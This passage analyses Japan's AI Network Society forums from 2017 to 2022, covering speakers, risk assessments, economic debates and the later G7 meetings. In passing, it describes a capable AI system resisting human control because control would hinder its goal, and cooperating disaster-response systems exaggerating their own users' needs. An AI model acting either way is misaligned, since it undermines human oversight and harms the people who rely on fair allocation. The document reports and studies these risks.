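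MIC published only Sudo's summary of the panel, not the exchanges, so the panelists' differences have to be pieced together from their separate remarks. None of them is on record as asking for a new binding law, but they disagreed about what to have instead and which danger mattered most. Carblanc wanted shared principles for all AI, while Corrado doubted that one approach could suit such different systems. Those positions are compatible as long as the principles stay general, but they conflict once someone writes the details. For example, a duty to explain every output matters little for a photo filter and a great deal for a system that reads X-rays. Bray's call for international safety standards went further than voluntary guidelines and was in tension with Arese Lucini's fear of too much regulation. On responsibility, Corrado spoke mainly of developers, whereas Shishido also wanted to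 ask how much care users should take. Felten worried most about unfair decisions, and Tallinn about losing control.

Sudo concluded that complex AI networks must not be allowed to run in an environment that people cannot control, and that a shared vision, worked out through discussion, had to come first. MIC also listed the non-regulatory, non-binding approach among the main directions of the debate. Sudo's slides had recommended this approach in almost the same words before anyone else spoke. Several foreign speakers clearly agreed, and the others may have too, but the forum did not reach this conclusion through debate.

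### The second day

The second day was longer, and a larger share of the speakers were Japanese. Research institutes presented their projects, and a round table and four panels, each with one foreign guest, discussed particular themes.

| Session | Moderator | Foreign panellist | Scheduled minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI networking and human society (round table) | Toyoaki Nishida | Marco Gilli, rector of the Politecnico di Torino | 60 |
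| Wealth and happiness | Hideaki Shiroyama | Cyrus Hodes, co-founder of the AI Initiative of the Future Society at Harvard's Kennedy School | 65 |
| Ethics | Takehiro Oya | David Heiner, a vice-president and lawyer at Microsoft | 75 |
| Increase of benefits | George Shishido | Marc Duranton of the French atomic energy commission | 60 |
| Management of risks | Koichi Hori | Georg Borges, a law professor at Saarland University | 75 |

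The most substantial contribution was Shiroyama's report on impact and risk assessment. It followed technology assessment, a method in which analysts try to map all of a technology's effects on society, good and bad, from a neutral position to help others decide. The Conference had begun with ten uses of AI: disaster response, vehicles, health, education, retail and logistics, manufacturing, agriculture, lending, public infrastructure and daily life. It assessed each twice, first with AI systems that work separately and then with systems that cooperate.

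Disaster response shows why the two stages matter. At the first stage, an AI system reads an earthquake victim's location and vital signs from a phone or wearable device and calls for rescue. The danger is that the system makes a wrong judgment and no one comes. At the second stage, many systems together distribute ambulances, supplies and rescue workers across the whole area. A victim without such a device may get lower priority or be missed entirely. Some systems may also exaggerate their own users' needs, making the overall distribution worse even though every system is doing its job. Shiroyama's suggested remedies included limits on the decisions people hand over to AI and common standards for communication between systems.

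The Conference included both risks that AI newly creates and risks that AI reduces, if an accident could still do wide damage. Self-driving cars, for example, would belong on the list even if they crashed less often than human drivers. Jobs were harder to classify. In the manufacturing example, the fall in the number of workers needed appears under impacts, next to better quality, rather than under risks. Shiroyama noted that such job losses have a good and a bad side, and put employment, inequality and income redistribution among the subjects for the next round, which was to start from people's lives. The 2016 conference had used sixteen sectors, ten of them industrial. Shiroyama proposed twelve fields, seven of which concerned individuals, including health, housing, work and leisure.

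The panels were more general, at least in MIC's record. At the round table, Nishida named education as the keyword. Shoko Suzuki, an education scholar at Kyoto University, doubted that top-down instruction would work for a new technological civilisation. Gilli, who also gave the day's keynote, wanted better connections, education and research across disciplines, so that people of different cultures could share the benefits.

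On wealth and happiness, Hodes called for continued international cooperation to gain growth and welfare while restraining the risks. Shiroyama said the definition of happiness would itself change, and suggested building a picture of the future society from concrete uses. In the ethics panel, Heiner said designers must consider privacy, accountability, transparency, fairness and inclusion if people are to trust AI. Oya asked what "humanity" is and what it would mean for it to change. Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, said researchers and the public had to talk to each other, and the public should also learn about the research.

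Duranton told the panel on benefits that trustworthy systems need security, safety and privacy built in. Shishido concluded that the rules by which societies balance different interests would have to change as the benefits grew. In the last panel, on risks, Borges supported internationally shared guidelines made up mainly of non-binding principles. In a closing assessment, Hori said that the participants broadly agreed on the direction and had little conflict at an abstract level, but that they now needed a more precise discussion of each field and technology.

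### The place of severe and long-term risk

Severe risk was on the programme but had no session of its own. Tallinn spoke for twenty minutes at an event that lasted fifteen hours, including breaks, and then joined a panel on a wider subject. Of the thirteen foreign speakers whose views MIC recorded, only Tallinn mentioned loss of control, though Horvitz came close with his unsafe scenarios. Most of the others spoke about fairness, privacy, accountability or the danger of regulating too soon.

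The organisers had addressed the subject, but only briefly. Sudo's slides listed ten kinds of risk, including the risk that an AI system might run wild and become difficult or impossible for people to control. Others included terrorists' use of autonomous weapons, the manipulation of voters, and a threat to human-centred values if AI surpassed human intelligence in some fields. The slides gave each of these a line or two, at the same level as data leaks and harm to consumers.

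In Shiroyama's assessment, loss of control meant that an AI system is attacked or develops a fault, people can no longer steer it, and the failure spreads through all the systems connected to it. This would be a serious accident, like a power cut that spreads across a grid. The assessment leaves out the case that worries researchers on existential risk, in which a capable system works properly and resists human control because control would interfere with its goal. The Conference also treated loss of control, hacking and unexplained faults as risks common to all ten uses once systems cooperate, so it left them out of the individual assessments. As a result, no one worked out how a loss of control might begin in a hospital or a factory, or what could stop it.

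### From the forum to the July draft

MIC had planned to use the results of the forum in the guidelines, but the nine principles the Conference published in July were the same nine Sudo had shown in March. Their order was also the same, except that safety now came before security. Bray had called safety the top priority, but nothing shows that this remark led to the change.

Felten, Horvitz, Carblanc and Heiner all raised fairness, bias or discrimination, and MIC listed fairness among the important considerations in its April record, but the July draft had no separate principle for it. The forum may have had more influence on the commentary beneath the principles, where a drafter could add a sentence without changing the list.

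The draft of the Conference's 2017 report has no separate heading for the forum. The heading on how the Conference revised the guidelines refers to the results of the public consultation "and so on", which could include the forum. The influence of Shiroyama's work is clearer, because the chapter on social and economic effects has the same division into a preliminary assessment and an assessment by field, with a further part on employment.

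The forum gave Japan another chance to press its case abroad. Frantz (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, an article written that October before an OECD conference on AI in Paris, mentioned the Tokyo forum directly after Takamatsu as a place where governments and others had discussed principles and safeguards. He called Japan "a strong voice" for international dialogue. Frantz had spoken at the forum, so he was not a neutral observer, but he was a senior official of the organisation that MIC most wanted to persuade.

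## The later forums and their change of theme

After the Tokyo forum, MIC held two more AI Network Society forums, both online, on 1 March 2021 and 1 March 2022. It had planned another for March 2020, under a different name, but cancelled it because of the pandemic. There is no record of a forum in 2018 or 2019, or after 2022.

| Date | English title | Place | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 March 2017 | AI Network Society Forum | University of Tokyo | Two days |
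| 12 March 2020 (called off) | International Forum on AI Economic Society | Mita Kaigisho, Tokyo | One day |
| 1 March 2021 | Global Forum on AI Network Society | Online | Eight and a half hours |
| 1 March 2022 | Global Forum on AI Network Society 2022 | Online | Five hours |

The Conference's own documents fit this list. The contents page of the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Report 2020 (Outline)* (2020) lists no section on a symposium, while its *Report 2021 (Overview)* (2021) has one. MIC's *令和６年度 AIネットワーク社会推進会議・AIガバナンス検討会 活動について* (2024), a work plan for fiscal 2024, lists as tasks updates to the AI Guidelines for Business, seminars to publicise them, and surveys.

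MIC and the OECD held a separate conference, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policy", at the OECD's conference centre in Paris on 26 and 27 October 2017. *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018) described it as an OECD conference "with MIC", so the ministry was a partner and not the host. A month earlier, an annex to the G7 ministers' declaration in Turin had mentioned the Japanese guidelines as an example of the discussions that followed the Takamatsu meeting. The Paris conference let MIC discuss the draft guidelines with other countries three months after their publication.

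### The forum planned for 2020

The theme changed with the forum that never took place. In its announcement, *International Forum on AI Economic Society (International Symposium)* (2020), MIC said it wanted an "inclusive AI economic society", in which people use AI and data, receive a share of the gains that reflects their contribution, and spread prosperity through society. The ministry was worried about the "data economy". Companies such as Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon had grown quickly by using data, an intangible asset that raises productivity but also concentrates wealth.

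The event page, *International Forum on AI Economic Society* (2020), advertised 400 free seats, with a lottery if more people applied. MIC postponed the forum ten days before it was due to take place, citing the government's new policy on the coronavirus (*Postponement of International Forum on AI Economic Society (International Symposium)*, 2020). The American economist Robert Gordon, Kazumasa Iwata and Arun Sundararajan of New York University were on the programme, and all three spoke a year later. The postponed forum's subtitle, "Data Economy Spurred by Artificial Intelligence", became the title of the first panel in 2021. The 2021 forum was therefore partly the postponed one, with sessions on the pandemic added.

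### Robots, platforms and the pandemic in 2021

Gordon, a professor at Northwestern University known for a history of American growth, argued in the keynote that robots and AI would not revolutionise productivity growth. American growth from 2010 to 2020 was 0.9 per cent a year, less than a quarter of the rate in the 1940s, even though people had expected AI and digital networks to speed up the economy. MIC's summary of the 2021 forum calls this figure the growth rate, but the context suggests Gordon meant productivity growth.

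Part of the argument concerned jobs. After Excel appeared, the number of American bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from two million to one million. The number of accountants and auditors rose from 500,000 to 1.7 million, and another two million people found work as analysts and financial managers. These figures amount to about three new jobs for each one lost, but they do not show that Excel created all the new jobs or that the bookkeepers got them.

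Gordon also denied that robots were a new force. Companies were already using them by 1990, and in 2018 they made up less than 0.6 per cent of American investment in durable goods. Gordon blamed job losses mainly on offshoring and competition from imports. The investment figure is good evidence about robots but weak evidence about AI, most of which is software. Gordon's other reason for doubt was that AI's intelligence was narrow and did not carry over from one task to another. That was a fair description of most systems in 2021, but general-purpose models have since made it out of date. Gordon did expect the labour market to keep splitting into highly skilled work and badly paid manual work that AI could not do.

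In the dialogue that followed, Iwata, a former deputy governor of the Bank of Japan, discussed Japan's labour productivity, which had been flat since the mid-1990s, whereas America's rose during the information revolution of 1994 to 2004. Iwata said this was because Japan had improved its semiconductors and hardware but not its software, in which American firms invested heavily. Skilled workers were also concentrated in large manufacturers, so smaller firms risked being left behind. According to Iwata, more than 80 per cent of Chinese companies in almost every industry were actively using AI, against 51 per cent of American and 39 per cent of Japanese ones. The two economists then turned from AI to ageing populations, American health insurance and the effect of a shrinking middle class on democracy.

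Sundararajan's lecture was about who makes the rules. Around the American presidential inauguration that January, large platform companies had taken it on themselves to keep public order (Twitter and Facebook, for example, had suspended Donald Trump's accounts). Sundararajan called this an unprecedented transfer of social responsibility and wanted the companies to clearly define and publish their responsibilities and rules. The lecture also dealt with bias. If an employer's past hiring data favours men, a system trained on it will keep favouring men until someone corrects it, so Sundararajan wanted fair data to serve as a benchmark.

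The panel on the data economy discussed what data is worth and who should control it. Banri Ito, an economist at Aoyama Gakuin University, said that data is hard to value because companies do not record it in their accounts, they keep much of it to themselves, and its worth depends on how they collect and use it. Taro Shimada of Toshiba said that data is worth almost nothing to anyone who cannot use it. He also thought that people own the data they generate by shopping or travelling, and that companies should not use it without their knowledge, let alone sell it. Yuichi Ota, who runs a data company, said that firms hold back data that affects their sales, but that if customers could pass on their own records, the data would in effect move between firms anyway.

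The pandemic panel was more about Japan's slow adoption of digital tools than about AI. Nanako Ishido of Keio University said that in April 2020 only 5 per cent of Japanese schools had given interactive online lessons, and that without Covid-19 the government's plan to give every pupil a device would not have gone ahead. Ko Ishiyama, the president of an AI company, described a product that monitors remote meetings between managers and their staff. It rates their relationship by measuring how often the junior person speaks and how long they smile. Ishiyama presented this as a way to make staff feel safer. Some employees would surely feel less safe, but MIC's summary records no objection from the panel.

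Yasushi Okuno of Kyoto University gave the most concrete case of AI helping against the virus in a separate lecture. His team had used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate how 2,128 existing drugs would act on proteins that the virus needs to multiply, and found a candidate, niclosamide. The calculation first took ten days, and better software later cut it to two. The screening was a physical simulation, to which Okuno wanted to add AI that would predict how to make a drug more active, more soluble and less toxic.

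The day ended with a discussion of governance. Hirano suggested that Japan had been able to contribute to the OECD and G20 principles partly because its soft law lay between European caution and American dislike of early regulation. Hirano also returned to the July 2017 argument over general AI. Some people still wanted to exempt general AI from soft law for the sake of science, but Hirano put the safety of society first. This was the closest anyone came to discussing the loss of control that Tallinn had raised in 2017.

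On liability, Hirano distinguished dangers that both sides can avoid from dangers that only one side can. If a pedestrian and the operator of a delivery robot could both have prevented a collision, a negligence rule gives each a reason to take care. If only the operator could have prevented it, strict liability (liability without proof of fault) appropriately puts the pressure on the operator. Soichiro Kozuka, a law professor, suggested that insurers could offer lower premiums to companies that adopt AI ethics, an idea similar to Shishido's "AI insurance" of 2017.

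### The value of data in 2022

In the 2022 keynote, Laura Veldkamp, a finance professor at Columbia University, took up the question that Ito had found so hard, how to value data in a world with AI. According to MIC's summary, *Global Forum on AI Network Society 2022* (2022), she argued that companies create more value when they use AI to turn data into knowledge. A supermarket's till records, for example, are worth little in storage, but a model trained on them can predict how much bread each branch will sell on a wet Monday. A firm with more data can produce more of this knowledge, so its value depends on how much data it has. Veldkamp attributed the growth of the largest American companies to their data more than to their buildings and machines.

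Turning data into knowledge also takes labour. A company needs people to manage the data, people to analyse it with older techniques, and people to draw knowledge from it with AI. The return on data depends on how much data and labour the company's methods require. Veldkamp advised firms to find the best ratio of data managers to analysts using older techniques, and then to hire more people who use AI.

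The evidence came from the labour market. Over the previous few years, companies had increased their hiring of AI workers faster than that of the other two groups, and they paid AI workers the most. Data rarely has a market price, so these wages are a useful indirect sign of what firms expect to gain from it. But AI workers were still few, and analysts with older skills still contributed more to the revenue that companies earned from data. Veldkamp did not consider this a serious objection. Even in the Industrial Revolution, according to MIC's summary, only 5 to 13 per cent of workers used the new technology. Veldkamp expected the share of companies' income that goes to workers to change as AI spread.

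The weakest point is the idea that the quantity of data determines a company's value. Shimada's remark from the year before and Veldkamp's own point about labour both count against it, since a firm with huge records and no one able to interpret them pays to store them and gains nothing. The summary also contains no formula or worked example, so a company that wanted to value its data would learn what to look at but not how to calculate the figure.

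Iwata again led the dialogue and asked whether algorithms that predict or algorithms that invent do more for growth. Veldkamp chose invention, arguing that AI will change how people produce knowledge, including the research behind new products, as the Industrial Revolution changed how they make goods. But Veldkamp thought that industries would take decades to adopt it. Iwata cited a study by the Japan Center for Economic Research in which full use of AI and connected devices raised Japan's growth from under 1 per cent to 5 per cent. This is far from Gordon's view, but it describes a best case, and by Iwata's figures fewer than 40 per cent of Japanese companies used AI. Veldkamp recommended watching how the share of income going to labour changes. The Japanese text in MIC's *国際シンポジウム「ＡＩネットワーク社会フォーラム2022」の概要（抜粋）* (2022) clearly refers to this share, but the English summary gives the "labor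 participation rate", which is a different statistic.

Richard Baldwin, a trade economist at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, was less reassuring than Gordon about office work. He argued that digital technology automates white-collar jobs and globalises them at the same time. An employer can give a translation to a machine or to a cheaper translator in another country. Such technology advances slowly at first and then extremely fast, so workers may have little warning. Gordon had used accountants to show that computers create jobs, but Baldwin listed bookkeeping and accounting among the work that software would replace fairly soon. Both claims can be true, since Gordon's was about the past and Baldwin's was about a more capable technology.

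Baldwin expected people to keep work that depends on ethics, creativity, curiosity and motivation, because it is hard to collect large amounts of data about these qualities. This already looks doubtful for creativity, now that generative models write and draw. Baldwin's advice that governments should help workers retrain and move to where the jobs are does not depend on this prediction.

The governance session had a more definite subject than in 2017, because the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and the panellists had a draft law to discuss. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, said that the field had moved from awareness to principles and was now putting those principles into practice. She explained that the EU draft regulated uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and set duties according to four levels of risk. An image-recognition program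 would therefore face strict rules in a high-risk use but few in a photo album. Rossi found IBM's principles similar to the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI, but added that companies had reasons for ethical conduct beyond obeying the law. IBM was not a neutral judge of the draft, because the company itself preferred regulation by use, as Takeshi Fukuda of IBM Japan said on the panel that followed.

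Sudo moderated that panel. Yasunori Mochizuki of the electronics company NEC did not want governance to hold back innovation or keep new firms out of the market. Hirano understood the wish for caution but feared that the EU's rules would delay innovation. Hirano also thought that the choice between hard and soft law had become too crude, and that it was more useful to ask what rule would be reasonable for each risk. Fukuda wanted national rules to be compatible, because a system that moves between countries may have to meet the strictest of their rules. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo said companies should work together on governance rather than compete over it. Sudo concluded that Japan should explain to the EU how much countries differ in their laws and industries, and cooperate on that basis.

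### Why economists replaced officials

MIC recorded remarks by thirteen foreign speakers in 2017, but only three in each of the later years. Gordon, Veldkamp and Baldwin were economists, Sundararajan taught at a business school, and Rossi worked for IBM. Andrew Wyckoff of the OECD, who spoke in 2021, was the only one from a public body. The foreign speakers gave lectures or took part in dialogues, but all the panelists were Japanese. In 2017 every panel had included at least one foreigner.

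An obvious explanation for the change is the Conference's Committee on AI Economy, which Iwata chaired. MIC's list of its members includes the vice-chair, Noriyuki Yanagawa, who was to interview Sundararajan in 2020. It also includes Hiroshi Ohashi, a University of Tokyo economist who led the group on data, to which Ito belonged, and moderated the forums' data panels in 2021 and 2022. The timing also fits, because MIC set up the committee in late 2018 and the first forum programme built around economics dates from early 2020.

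The overlap does not prove that the committee chose the speakers. MIC linked the 2020 forum to recommendations made at the G20 ministers' meeting of June 2019, so the committee and the forum may both have come from a wider interest within the ministry.

The committee also does not explain why foreign officials disappeared from the panels. The draft programme, *AI経済社会フォーラム（International Forum on AI Economic Society）* (2020), had the same economic theme and still included the EU's ambassador to Japan, Patricia Flor, and a deputy director from the OECD, Dirk Pilat. The head of IICP, Tomoyoshi Inoue, was to moderate Pilat's panel, a rare stage appearance for the institute's chief. The foreign officials dropped out only when the event went online. Time zones may have played a part, since the governance panels began at 4.35 in the afternoon in Tokyo, which was 2.35 in the morning in New York, but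 this would not have affected an ambassador living in Tokyo.

A better reason may be that MIC no longer needed the officials in the same way. In 2017 it wanted foreign support for a draft, but by 2021 the OECD had adopted its principles and the Conference had finished its own guidelines. MIC could also report to other governments outside the forums, as when Japan told the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy in April 2021 about the forum held the month before.

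### Meetings of governments

In 2022 Sudo told the audience that Japan would host the G7 the following year and was preparing proposals on AI. Since then MIC's main international events on AI have been meetings of governments. MIC, the Digital Agency and METI held the G7 digital and technology ministers' meeting in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April 2023, attended by G7 members, invited countries and international organisations, according to MIC's *G7群馬高崎デジタル・技術大臣会合*.

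The Internet Governance Forum, held in Kyoto in October 2023, is a United Nations event in which governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society take part on an equal footing. According to MIC's *Results of the Internet Governance Forum Kyoto 2023* (2023), it included a special session on AI with Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. Its openness made it more like the AI Network Society forums, though Japan was hosting the UN's conference rather than its own.

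The Hiroshima AI Process now has a Friends Group of countries and regions that support its aims. The group held its second in-person meeting at the Hotel New Otani in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. It had 65 members shortly beforehand, including recent arrivals Senegal, Peru and Morocco, according to MIC's March 2026 paper on the Conference's activities. The paper lists ministers, senior officials and AI companies as participants. Companies and other organisations have a parallel Partners Community, with 38 members.

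Guests at a public symposium speak for themselves. Gordon could argue that AI would do little for productivity, even though the ministry hosting him promotes it, and nobody had to reconcile his view with Iwata's hopes. Anyone could register for free, and afterwards MIC only had to publish a summary. At the Friends Group, ministers represent their governments and the host wants them to agree on a position. In *令和8年版 情報通信白書の公表にあたって* (2026), the foreword to its white paper, MIC reported that its minister had called for joint action towards safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and that the group's 66 countries, regions and other members had agreed. Such an agreement commits governments, which a lecture cannot do, but its wording has to suit all of them, so there is little room for dissent like Gordon's.
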